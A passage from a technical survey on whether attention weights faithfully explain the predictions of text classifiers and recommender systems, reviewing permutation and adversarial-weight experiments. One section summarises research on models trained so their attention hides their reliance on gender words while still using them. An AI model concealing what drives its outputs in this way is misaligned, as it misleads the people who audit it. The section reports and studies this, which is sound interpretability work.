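| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The six scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.83, as the formula predicts. The median absolute change is 1.2 for the model that favours A and 0.9 for the model that favours B, so both outputs are clearly sensitive to the weights.

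In longer histories, the median can miss rare but large changes. Suppose a user has watched 200 films, of which one matches the candidate with strength 10 and the rest with strength 0. The model gives a weight of 0.5 to one of the irrelevant films and divides the other 0.5 equally among the rest, so the candidate scores 0.025. Only one shuffle in 200 moves the large weight to the relevant film, which raises the score to 5. The others leave the score unchanged, so the median change is zero. In about six out of ten runs of the test, none of the 100 shuffles would move the large weight to the relevant film. If that film had initially had the large weight, nearly every shuffle would have cut the score from 5 to 0.025. The mean squared change or the largest change is therefore worth reporting alongside the median.

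### When the output barely changes

A small change has several possible causes, and only some of them count against the weights as an explanation.

Shuffling has little effect when the weights are nearly equal. Since $\sum(\alpha_i - 1/n)^2$ equals $\sum \alpha_i^2 - 1/n$, the standard deviation of the shuffled scores is the standard deviation of the matches multiplied by $\sqrt{\sum \alpha_i^2 - 1/n}$. If half of a 200-film history has weights of 0.004 and the other half 0.006, that factor is only 0.014. If one film has a weight of 0.5 and the rest share the remainder equally, the factor is about 0.5. Pandey and colleagues say that one attention-based method became less reliable on long histories because the weights drifted towards equality. Nearly equal weights can still be faithful, because they correctly show that no single film dominates the average. A heat map of them would mislead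 if it stretched its colours so that 0.006 looked dark and 0.004 looked pale.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, also check the dataset as a whole by retraining the model with all attention weights fixed at equal values. If that model predicts just as well, they argue, the task doesn't need attention, and an output that stays the same when the weights are shuffled is no evidence against attention as an explanation. Such an output is hardly evidence in favour either, and they advise against using the weights as explanations in these cases.

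The history items may also be so alike that it makes little difference which gets the most weight. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found this in text models built on LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and carry information forward. They measured how similar the word vectors were by their conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean vector, which is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. On film reviews from IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. They then trained a version with a penalty on conicity, which reduced it to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Across their datasets, shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of the models trained with the penalty much more than those of the ordinary models.

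That result supports the similarity account, although the penalty produces a different model and may have changed other things too. Conicity is only a rough guide to what a shuffle will do. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but a model that uses only their second entry would treat them as opposites. For a recommender, the spread of the matches $s_i$ is more informative, because it measures similarity only in the respect that affects the candidate's score. If a user has watched eight *Star Trek* films and the candidate is a ninth, shuffling the weights among the eight may not change the score. "Because you watched *Star Trek* films" would still be a faithful explanation, but the weights would not justify singling out the film with the largest one.

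A third possibility is that the output is saturated. Many ranking models turn a raw score into a click probability with a sigmoid, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If a shuffle lowers the raw score from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. A drop of the same size from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Measuring the change in the raw score avoids this problem.

Or the prediction may depend mainly on the routes that bypass attention, and then the weights really don't explain it.

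Vashishth and colleagues offer another explanation, for models that classify a single text. In such a model the query is the same trained vector for every input, so a word's raw score depends only on that word's own vector. They show that the layer then resembles a gate, a common component that scales each vector up or down, and they argue that its weights don't reflect the model's reasoning. By that argument, attention weights would be less reliable as explanations in a recommender with a fixed query than in NAIS or the Deep Interest Network, which compare each history item with the candidate. The layer does resemble a gate, but that doesn't explain why shuffling the weights should have little effect. If a gate let one film through and blocked the others, a shuffle that let a different film through instead would produce a very different score.

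A few quick measurements can separate most of these causes. Inspecting the weights shows whether they are nearly equal, and comparing the matches or value vectors shows whether the items are alike. To check for another route, a researcher can replace the attention layer's whole output with its average over many users, much as Le and colleagues did with individual heads. If the prediction doesn't change, it depends very little on anything specific to this user that passes through the layer. If it does change, the prediction depends on the layer's output but not on which item gets which weight.

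Wiegreffe and Pinter raise a more basic objection to treating an unchanged output as a failure. They hold that attention provides one possible explanation, so finding other weights that lead to the same output doesn't rule out the original ones. This is reasonable when items in the history are redundant. If a user has watched both *Paddington* films and either would have been enough for the system to recommend the third, naming one of them is not wrong. The argument is weaker when almost any set of weights gives the same result, because the user could then be shown practically any film in the history as the reason.

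### When the output changes

A large change shows that the output depends on the weights, but not that the item with the largest weight was the main reason for the recommendation.

The model that gives film B a weight of 0.7 passes the test comfortably, because the median change of 0.9 is most of its score of 1.2. But removing B and rescaling the other two weights to sum to one raises the score from 1.2 to 1.67. The user would read "because you watched B", although the candidate would have scored higher without B. In the model that gives A the most weight, removing A lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.33, as one would hope. The median changes of 0.9 and 1.2 barely reflect this difference.

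In this simple model, the effect of removing item $i$ is

$$S_{-i} - S = \frac{\alpha_i\,(S - s_i)}{1 - \alpha_i}.$$

The score rises whenever the item's match is below the current weighted average. A large weight makes the effect bigger but doesn't determine its direction. B's match of 1 is slightly below 1.2, so B lowers the average. *Alien* also lowered the average in the *Interstellar* example, where the median change over the six orderings is about 0.63, more than the score itself.

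Which film counts as most important depends partly on the measure. B contributes the most if contribution is weight multiplied by match, which gives 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A. Measured by removal, A supports the candidate most, since the score falls to 0.75 without it. The permutation test can't show which film is most important, because it moves all the weights at once and returns a single number for the whole history, with no separate results for A and B to compare with their weights.

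The extreme case of the 200 films is a partial exception. The median change is large there only if attention is concentrated on the one film that matters, so a large change does support the explanation. Few real histories depend so heavily on one film, and a researcher would need to examine the individual matches to identify one that does.

### Scores and lists can disagree

Permuting the weights can change every score without changing the recommendations. Suppose a second candidate matches films A, B and C with strengths 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5, each half a point less than the first candidate's. If both candidates use the same weights, as they do in SASRec, the second always scores half a point less. The first candidate's score can fall from 2.2 to −0.2, and it will still rank above the second.

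The variance formula also applies to the gap between the two candidates' scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between their matches with history item $i$, the gap is $\sum \alpha_i d_i$, and its variance under shuffling is the earlier expression with $d_i$ in place of $s_i$. Here every $d_i$ is 0.5, so the variance is zero. A third candidate, with matches of 0, 1 and 2, scores 0.4 against the first candidate's 2.2 under the original weights, but 1.6 against −0.2 when A and C exchange weights. Shuffling therefore reorders candidates that match different parts of the history, and tends to preserve the order of those that match the same part.

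NAIS calculates separate weights for each candidate, so a researcher must choose whether to shuffle each candidate's weights independently or apply the same reordering of the history to all of them. With independent shuffles, the variance of the gap between two candidates' scores is the sum of the scores' variances. Even nearly identical candidates will then often change places because they received different shuffles. Using the same reordering for every candidate avoids this.

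A recommendation list can also stay the same when the model's internal state changes substantially. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend books, films and games. They changed only the user's stated gender, age or race, then measured the shift in the top-ten list (one minus the rank-biased overlap) and the shift in the model's internal vectors. The correlation between the two shifts across users rarely exceeded 0.22, and some users got stable lists despite large internal changes. The study altered the prompt, not the attention weights, but a permutation test that reports only list overlap would also miss such internal changes.

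The appropriate measure depends on whether the explanation is about an item's rank or its score. "This film is in your list because you watched A" is a claim about rank, so a shuffle that lowers all scores equally doesn't contradict it. "We predict that you will rate this film 4.5 because you watched A" is a claim about a score.

### Weights the model would never compute

A shuffle can produce weights that the model could not produce for any input. Suppose a user has played the same song twice and the model, like NAIS, ignores the order of the history. Both plays have the same key vector and are compared with the same query, so the attention formula must give them equal weights. A shuffle may well give one of them 0.6 and the other 0.01.

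Wiegreffe and Pinter's main criticism of Jain and Wallace's experiments is that the parameters that compute the weights were trained together with the rest of the network, and inserting other weights by hand cuts that connection. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining* (2021) likewise argues that if no change to the input could produce the altered weights, the experiment reveals little about whether attention is faithful. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the weights they found by deliberate search may be unlikely under the trained attention layer.

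Permuted weights may be ones the model could never have produced. This doesn't matter if the test is meant to show only whether the output depends on the weights, just as an engineer can learn what a valve controls by turning it to a position it never reaches in normal use. But impossible weights can't show what the model would have recommended had it attended to other films, because the model would never have been in that state.

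The problem also casts more doubt on large output changes than on small ones. The later layers of a network were trained on the averages that normal weights produce, so an unusual average may make them behave erratically and change the output for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Pandey and colleagues raise the same concern about tests that blank out history items. Shuffling is milder than blanking in one respect, since the result is still a weighted average of the user's own items and stays within the range they span. An output that doesn't change under 100 arbitrary shuffles is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because erratic behaviour would normally change it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own solution was to train a second model whose attention layer computes the alternative weights itself.

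## Permutation and replacement tests in text models

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with text classifiers, and most of the evidence still comes from them. Researchers who study recommenders have adopted the permutation test, and often the conclusion drawn from it. But the text results depended heavily on the model's architecture and the task, so that conclusion doesn't automatically apply to recommenders.

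### Ten datasets and two encoders

Jain and Wallace trained attention models on ten English datasets. Seven have two possible labels. In five of these, the models had to distinguish positive from negative film reviews (IMDB) or single sentences from reviews (SST), posts about hockey from posts about baseball, business news from world news, and tweets that mention a bad reaction to a drug from tweets that don't. The other two use hospital discharge notes, one to detect diabetes and one to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia. The remaining three datasets contain questions about CNN news articles, questions about short artificial stories (bAbI), and pairs of sentences (SNLI), where the model decides whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither.

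They also compared encoders, the part of a model that turns words into vectors before attention averages them. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each position can hold traces of every other word. An attention weight on "waste" then applies to a vector that may also summarise the rest of the sentence. The simpler alternative, which they call the average encoder, transforms each word's vector separately, so the weight applies to "waste" alone.

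### What shuffling did

One IMDB reviewer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave the cinema and ends by calling the film a waste of time. The BiLSTM gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stood out in the attention heat map. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

That number understates the change because the output was saturated near zero. The raw score moved by about 0.5 if the probability rose, or 0.9 if it fell, and the same shifts would change a probability of 0.5 by 0.12 or 0.22. The predicted label stayed the same, though, so this model didn't need its attention on "waste" to recognise a bad review.

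Jain and Wallace found many such cases across their datasets, including texts in which one word held most of the attention. A likely reason is the similarity between LSTM vectors that Mohankumar and colleagues measured. If a BiLSTM has spread "this review is negative" across all its positions, it makes little difference to the prediction which position gets the largest weight.

The diabetes notes were an exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the prediction drops when those words get little attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to another exception in the same results, the questions about CNN articles, where shuffling had much more effect than on the two-label datasets. They call this task the most open-ended of the set.

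### Agreement with gradients

Jain and Wallace also checked whether attention weights rank words in the same order as gradient-based importance. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on roughly two thirds of the pairs when τ is 0.37 and on more than four fifths when it is 0.65. The table shows averages for six of the tasks, with a range where the figures differ between classes.

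| Task | BiLSTM | Average encoder |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

Part of the gap follows from how they computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in the average encoder a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that word's vector. The weight appears on both sides of the comparison, which guarantees some agreement. In the BiLSTM, a word also affects the output through the vectors at other positions, each with its own weight, so its gradient is less closely tied to its own attention weight. Leave-one-out importance doesn't involve fixing the weights, and it also agreed more with attention in the average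 encoder, by about 0.375 on average, so the difference between the encoders is real. When a model pools separate vectors, the attention weight helps determine an input's effect, but other factors can outweigh it, as in the earlier example of *Alien*.

Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the true measure of importance when they interpret the low BiLSTM figures. They concede that long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, so attention might agree with the other measures about the top few words and disagree only about the rest. But they note that gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other considerably better than attention agrees with either, on every dataset except SNLI. Noise from irrelevant words should have lowered that agreement too.

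### Searching for very different weights

Random shuffles are a blunt way to find out whether other weights would give the same output. Jain and Wallace therefore also ran a search. For each text, an optimiser looked for what they call adversarial attention weights $\tilde\alpha$, which are as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ but leave the prediction almost the same:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

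JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here has a maximum of 0.69, reached when two sets of weights share no words. The search often got close to that limit. In the review above, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights one of them is misleading. The diabetic patients were again an exception, since the search had trouble finding very different weights for them.

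Such a search is easy in long texts because the weights can change in many ways without changing the output. An average IMDB review has 179 words, each with its own attention weight, but the output is a single number. The weights must sum to one and keep the output fixed, and these two conditions leave 177 independent directions in which the weights can move. With three inputs there is only one. In the earlier example with films A, B and C, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gave a score of 2.2. The other weights that give 2.2 range from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and A always has the most weight. Alternative weights therefore almost always exist, and they count against an explanation only to the extent that they can differ from the original weights.

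Preserving a whole ranked list while changing the attention weights is harder than preserving one score. The surest way is to keep the weighted average unchanged, which imposes one condition for each entry in the vector. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) shows that this is still possible whenever the number of inputs exceeds the number of entries by more than one. For a history of 200 films and vectors of 64 numbers, the weights can change in at least 135 independent directions. They can move in a given direction only until one weight reaches zero.

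Naim and Asher propose removing from the weights every component that has no effect on the average. Any two sets of weights that produce the same average then leave the same remainder, which they call efficient attention and suggest using as the explanation. The idea is sensible, but they are wrong to claim that the remainder can never be negative. If films A, B and C have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the procedure turns them into 0.78, 0.33 and −0.11. The score stays the same, but −0.11 cannot be presented to a user as film C's share of the attention.

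### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the gradient results but criticize the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace search for these weights separately for each text, without requiring the results to have anything in common, whereas a real attention layer computes its weights for all texts with a single set of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore argue that an alternative explanation needs an alternative model that would produce it.

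They ran four experiments, and the table below shows three of them. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, retrained with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
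| LSTM, trained to attend elsewhere | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, ordinary LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained with equal weights to check whether a task needs attention at all. On the news and newsgroup datasets, which the table leaves out, the score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, and they dropped both datasets from the rest of the study. The score fell about as much on SST, but they kept it as a borderline case. It fell most on Diabetes, which is also where Jain and Wallace's shuffles had a clear effect.

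Another experiment, not in the table, measured how much attention weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more copies of each model from different random starting values. The copies produced similar weights on SST, but their weights differed a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for this group less impressive. The variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to display the weights, since two equally good training runs could highlight different words in the same note.

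The word-by-word model is a diagnostic that processes each word without access to its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter forced it to use weights from elsewhere, both in training and in testing. On all four datasets, it did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and better with its own weights than with equal weights. They conclude that the LSTM's attention marks words that are informative in their own right. The result is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because another model's success with the weights doesn't show that the LSTM's predictions depended on them.

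### Models trained to attend elsewhere

The remaining experiment meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's own demand for an alternative model. They trained a new LSTM to copy the predictions of the ordinary one while using different attention weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_{\text{new}}, \hat y_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{old}}).$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart but makes the copying less accurate. The table uses $\lambda = 0.001$.

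On IMDB, a network trained only to copy the predictions ended up with weights at a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.043 from the original. With $\lambda = 0.001$ the divergence was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, yet the predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average and the F1 score did not drop. On diabetes, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar divergence of 0.646, so the attention weights couldn't change that much without reducing accuracy.

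Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how freely the weights can move, because it could reach the largest divergences with smaller changes in the predictions. They also stress the last row of the table, which shows that the word-by-word model did worse on IMDB and SST with the adversarial weights than with equal weights. Yet the LSTM that produced the IMDB weights scored 0.905 with them. The most likely explanation is that the LSTM's vectors carry the sentiment of the whole review, so the model can attend to uninformative words without hurting its predictions.

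Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply therefore narrows Jain and Wallace's conclusion without overturning it. Ordinary training tends to put attention on informative words, which makes the heat maps plausible. But an LSTM for film reviews can work without this attention pattern, so researchers can't tell from a heat map alone which words its prediction depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should make researchers hesitate before looking to attention for the one true explanation.

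### Attention that hides what a model uses

The alternative weights in these experiments only had to differ from the original weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to keep attention away from particular words that the models needed for the task.

In their clearest test, the models classified Wikipedia biographies as being about a man or a woman. The researchers had assigned the labels from the pronouns, so a model needed the pronouns to do well. A BiLSTM classified 63 per cent of the biographies correctly with the pronouns blanked out and all of them correctly with the pronouns present, when 97 per cent of its attention was on the pronouns. After training that discouraged attention to the pronouns, it still classified every biography correctly, but their share of the attention was practically zero.

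To find out how the models did this, Pruthi and colleagues then set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the trained networks. The BiLSTM still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, because it had copied the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. They also tested a model that applies attention directly to separate word vectors and so cannot copy information between them. Its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. It had put only a few per cent of its attention on the pronouns but still relied on them, because it had made their vectors so much longer that they could dominate the weighted average.

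The manipulation didn't always succeed. When the task was to judge a film review with an unrelated sentence attached, the two simpler models lost accuracy once training discouraged attention to the review. BERT, a large Transformer, kept its accuracy above 90 per cent while paying almost no attention to the review.

A small study shows how misleading the result can be. Three graduate students looked at predictions of whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, with the most attended words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. Both models were about 96 per cent accurate and used gender, since accuracy dropped to around 93 per cent without it. Nobody established how many individual predictions gender had influenced, so 66 per cent can't be treated as the correct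 figure, but zero is clearly wrong.

These models show that attention weights can conceal what drives a prediction, but not how often they do. Ordinary training doesn't reward concealment, but it doesn't penalize long vectors or copied information either, and both can unintentionally make the weights a poor guide to what drives the predictions.

### Single texts, pairs and translation

Jain and Wallace's strongest results came from classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues repeated the analysis on a wider range of tasks and found very different results. They replaced the attention weights with equal, random or shuffled ones and measured how much accuracy fell. They tested equal and random weights both by retraining the model with them and by inserting them into a model that had already learned its own.

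The table gives results for their basic attention model. Scores are percentage accuracy, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The last three columns show how many points the model lost.

| Dataset | Original score | Equal weights, retrained | Equal weights, inserted | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (single text) | 90.7 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
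| Yelp (single text) | 66.7 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| SNLI (pair) | 75.7 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| CNN questions (pair) | 63.4 | 30.8 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 BLEU | 10.4 | 29.4 | 29.7 |

Across all their datasets, Vashishth and colleagues report that retraining with equal attention weights causes an average relative performance loss of 49.5 per cent for pairs of texts and 51.2 per cent for translation. For single texts they report 0.1 per cent, although the accuracies they list give about 0.6 per cent.

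They take the single-text results as support for Jain and Wallace, but the last two columns complicate that. Shuffling lowered the Yelp model's accuracy by 7.8 points, more than a tenth of its original value, and lowered a second architecture's accuracy by 10.7 points on the same data. Retraining with equal weights, like retraining NARRE without reviews, is weak evidence of whether the original model used its attention weights. The original IMDB and Yelp models evidently did use them for at least some predictions.

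The collapse on pairs results from how the model is built. In the basic pair model, attention averages the vectors of the first text only, and the classifier receives nothing but that average. The second text can affect the classifier only through the attention weights, so making the weights equal removes its influence completely. Without the second text, a model can hardly determine whether one sentence implies another, and accuracy on SNLI fell to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. The experiment therefore shows only that attention is indispensable in this design.

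Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction, using 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. On IMDB, 84 per cent of predictions were correct after shuffling, although the annotators found the most attended words irrelevant in 88 per cent of cases. On bAbI, shuffling reduced the share of correct predictions from 98 to 24 per cent. This drop is again evidence that the output depends on the weights, while the annotators' ratings measure plausibility.

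In models with self-attention, however, shuffling the weights in one layer after another substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task, including tasks on single texts. The models tested were fine-tuned BERT models and a Transformer for translation. So the claim that attention hardly matters for single texts holds, at most, for a recurrent encoder with one attention layer on top.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

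Later work has mostly used other interventions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says the 2019 criticisms led researchers towards changing or removing whole attention heads. It also says Jain and Wallace found different weights that gave identical predictions, which is slightly too strong, since their search allowed predictions to differ by 0.01 or 0.05. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original dispute was largely about encoder models that classify text, and studies the question in language models that generate text.

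The closest recent work to a repeat of the permutation test comes from marketing. *LiDDA* (Bencina, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn model that predicts whether a sequence of emails, advertisements and other contacts will end in a conversion, such as a sign-up. LinkedIn divides the credit for each conversion among the contacts according to their attention weights, so it matters a great deal what the weights mean. Bencina and colleagues used only one attention layer because stacked layers make the weights harder to interpret.

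Bencina and colleagues trained 30 models with normal attention and 30 more whose attention weights they shuffled when making predictions. The median area under the ROC curve fell from 0.956 to 0.928 with shuffling. This area is the chance that the model ranks a random sequence that ended in a conversion above a random one that didn't, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent. They conclude that the weights have some explanatory power.

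The increase in errors is large in relative terms, but the model kept most of its ability after the shuffle. One reason is that the two kinds of sequence contain noticeably different contacts, as Bencina and colleagues observe, and shuffling the weights doesn't change which contacts are present. The model also receives separate vectors for the person and their company. The test measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so LinkedIn can't use it to determine whether a particular email deserved 40 per cent of the credit for a particular sign-up.

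*CVTA* (2026) reports a related check on a model that predicts medical measurements over time. Setting the weights of the three least attended variables to zero barely changed the model's errors, which *CVTA* counts as evidence that the weights are faithful. But removing an input with a tiny weight from a weighted average changes little unless the input's vector is unusually long, so the model would probably have passed this half of the test whatever the large weights meant.

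Vector length matters in language models too. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares four ways to predict how much a language model's performance drops when words are removed. Raw attention weights were worse predictors than a measure that also accounts for the vectors the weights multiply.

### From text models to recommenders

None of the text experiments involved a recommender, so any lesson for recommenders is an inference from similarities in design. Those similarities suggest different lessons for different models.

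NAIS and the Deep Interest Network apply attention directly to the vectors of separate items, much as the average encoder does with words. Nothing mixes the items beforehand, so a weight on *Alien* applies only to *Alien*. Shuffling the weights should therefore affect these models more than a BiLSTM, and the weights should agree better with gradients. The main reason for caution is that a film with a small weight could still dominate the average if its vector is long, as in Pruthi and colleagues' work.

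These recommenders also resemble the pair tasks, because they compare a history with a candidate, but their attention should be less indispensable than it was on SNLI. In NAIS the candidate affects the score through its match with each history item as well as through the weights. Making all the weights equal turns NAIS into something close to FISM, which is a working recommender. The loss of accuracy should therefore be far smaller than the 50 per cent that Vashishth and colleagues found for pairs. A small loss wouldn't mean that the weights have no influence on individual recommendations.

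SASRec and BERT4Rec, like a BiLSTM, mix information across items before the last attention layer. Several positions may be nearly interchangeable by then, although skip connections make this less likely. Shuffling the attention weights in only the last layer could therefore change little, even in a model that depends heavily on attention in earlier layers. Vashishth and colleagues' results with BERT suggest that shuffling the weights in every layer would seriously reduce performance.

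The kind of output may matter as much as the architecture. Most of Jain and Wallace's tasks assign one of two labels to a long text, and many different weighted averages lead to the same label. A recommender ranks thousands of items, so shuffling the attention weights can leave the top film in place but still reorder the nine below it.

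## Permutation tests in recommenders

The most direct permutation test of a recommender's attention weights is in a six-page poster paper that Matamoros Aragon and colleagues presented in 2023, using data on 20 people. They shuffled one set of weights in a graph model, saw the predicted scores change, and concluded that the prediction would differ if attention had a different focus. Two studies from 2026 use related shuffles, and a larger group of papers compares learned weights with equal ones.

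### A graph model with two sets of weights

The Milano-Bicocca model represents users and films as a graph, with a link wherever a user has rated a film. Each user $u$ has a profile $y^{(u)}$ of their ratings. The model has two attention mechanisms, one over users and one over films.

The weights over users are called similarity coefficients. The model first computes the cosine similarity between every pair of profiles. This similarity is 1 if two users' ratings are proportional and 0 if they have rated no film in common. The model then passes each user's similarities through a learned transformation and a softmax, which gives one weight per user. It uses these weights to combine the users' transformed similarities into a single vector.

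The weights over films are called recommendation coefficients. For a user $u$ and a film $i$ that the user has rated, the raw score is

$$e_{ui} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(w \cdot [h_u \,\|\, h_i]\big).$$

Here $h_u$ and $h_i$ are the vectors of the user and the film, $\|$ joins them end to end, and $w$ is a learned vector. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. A softmax over the films the user has rated turns the raw scores into the coefficients $\alpha_{ui}$. Passing a weighted average of the film vectors through a non-linear function gives a second vector. A final layer takes both vectors and predicts the user's rating for every film.

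The model recommends the film with the highest predicted score, provided that some user with a large similarity coefficient rated it highly. The resulting explanation is that the film is a good suggestion because someone similar to you rated it highly.

Matamoros Aragon and colleagues apply a single cut-off, which they describe as large, to the predicted score, the similarity coefficient and the past rating. Since the similarity coefficients sum to one, a cut-off above 0.5 would let at most one user qualify as similar. The printed equations for these coefficients also contain no term for the user who receives the recommendation. Taken literally, they give everyone the same weights, so everyone would be shown the same "similar" user. The notation elsewhere in the paper suggests that the researchers intended a separate set of coefficients for each user.

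### Training the weights to match the ratings

In most recommenders, training adjusts the attention weights only through their effect on the predictions. The Milano-Bicocca model also trains the recommendation coefficients directly. Its loss, with the minus signs that the printed formula omits, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j y_j \log \hat{y}_j \;-\; \sum_j y_j \log \alpha_{uj},$$

where $y_j$ is the user's observed rating of film $j$ and $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted score. The first term pulls the predictions towards the ratings, and the second pulls the recommendation coefficients towards them too. Because the coefficients sum to one, the second term is lowest when each equals the film's share of the user's total rating. A user who gave three films 5, 3 and 2 stars would ideally get coefficients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

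The researchers added this term because they reason that an explanation is faithful if the coefficients influence the choice of film as much as possible, and that training should therefore bring the coefficients and the scores closer together. But the second term rewards agreement with the ratings, which is different from influence. If the final layer ignored the weighted average of films and predicted everything from the similarity vector, the second term could still reach its minimum. The coefficients and the predictions would then resemble each other because both fit the same ratings, even though neither affected the other.

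The term also limits how far the result applies to other recommenders. NAIS, SASRec and the Deep Interest Network have no such term, so their weights need not follow the user's ratings. A user also learns little from a coefficient that does follow her ratings, because she already knows which films she liked.

A further side effect weakens the test: the target weights are fairly flat if they are proportional to the usual one-to-five ratings. For a user with 100 rated films and an average of 3.5 stars, a five-star film has a target of 0.014 and a one-star film 0.003, compared with an equal share of 0.01. Shuffling weights this close together tends to change a weighted average very little, as the variance formula implies.

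### What the shuffle showed

Matamoros Aragon and colleagues randomly shuffled the positions of the trained recommendation coefficients. They used MovieLens ratings cut down to 20 users and 250 films. They plot the scores before and after the shuffle and report that the scores changed.

The paper reports its result only as a plot. It doesn't give the distance between the two sets of scores, the number of shuffles or a comparison of rankings. The researchers call their findings preliminary and qualitative, and leave the measurement to future work.

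Shuffling the weights was almost guaranteed to change the output. If the weights are unequal and the film vectors differ, a shuffle will alter the average at least slightly, and most final layers will pass on some of the difference. Jain and Wallace also saw their outputs change, but took the small size of the change as a sign that the weights explained little. The two papers could therefore have reported changes of the same size but opposite conclusions. Interpreting the Milano-Bicocca result requires knowing whether the change was large enough to put a different film at the top of anyone's list.

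A more basic problem is that the test and the explanation concern different weights. The explanation names a similar user, whom the model picks using the similarity coefficients, but the researchers shuffled the recommendation coefficients. If the same film stayed on top after the shuffle, the user would see the same explanation. Shuffling the similarity coefficients among the 20 users would have tested the explanation.

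The conclusion that a different focus would give a different prediction is therefore true only in a weak sense, for this model and these 20 users. Even a large, well-measured change would not have settled whether the attention weights faithfully explain the predictions. A faithful explanation requires predictions to be sensitive to the weights, but the example of *Alien* showed that this sensitivity is not enough.

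### Exchanging weights between users

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *User-Adaptive Fusion of Multiple Foundation Models for Recommender Systems*, report a different kind of shuffle. Their recommender, UF²O, describes each product with four large pretrained models. Two of these turn the product's title into a vector and two do the same for its picture. UF²O calculates a separate recommendation score from each model's vectors and combines the scores:

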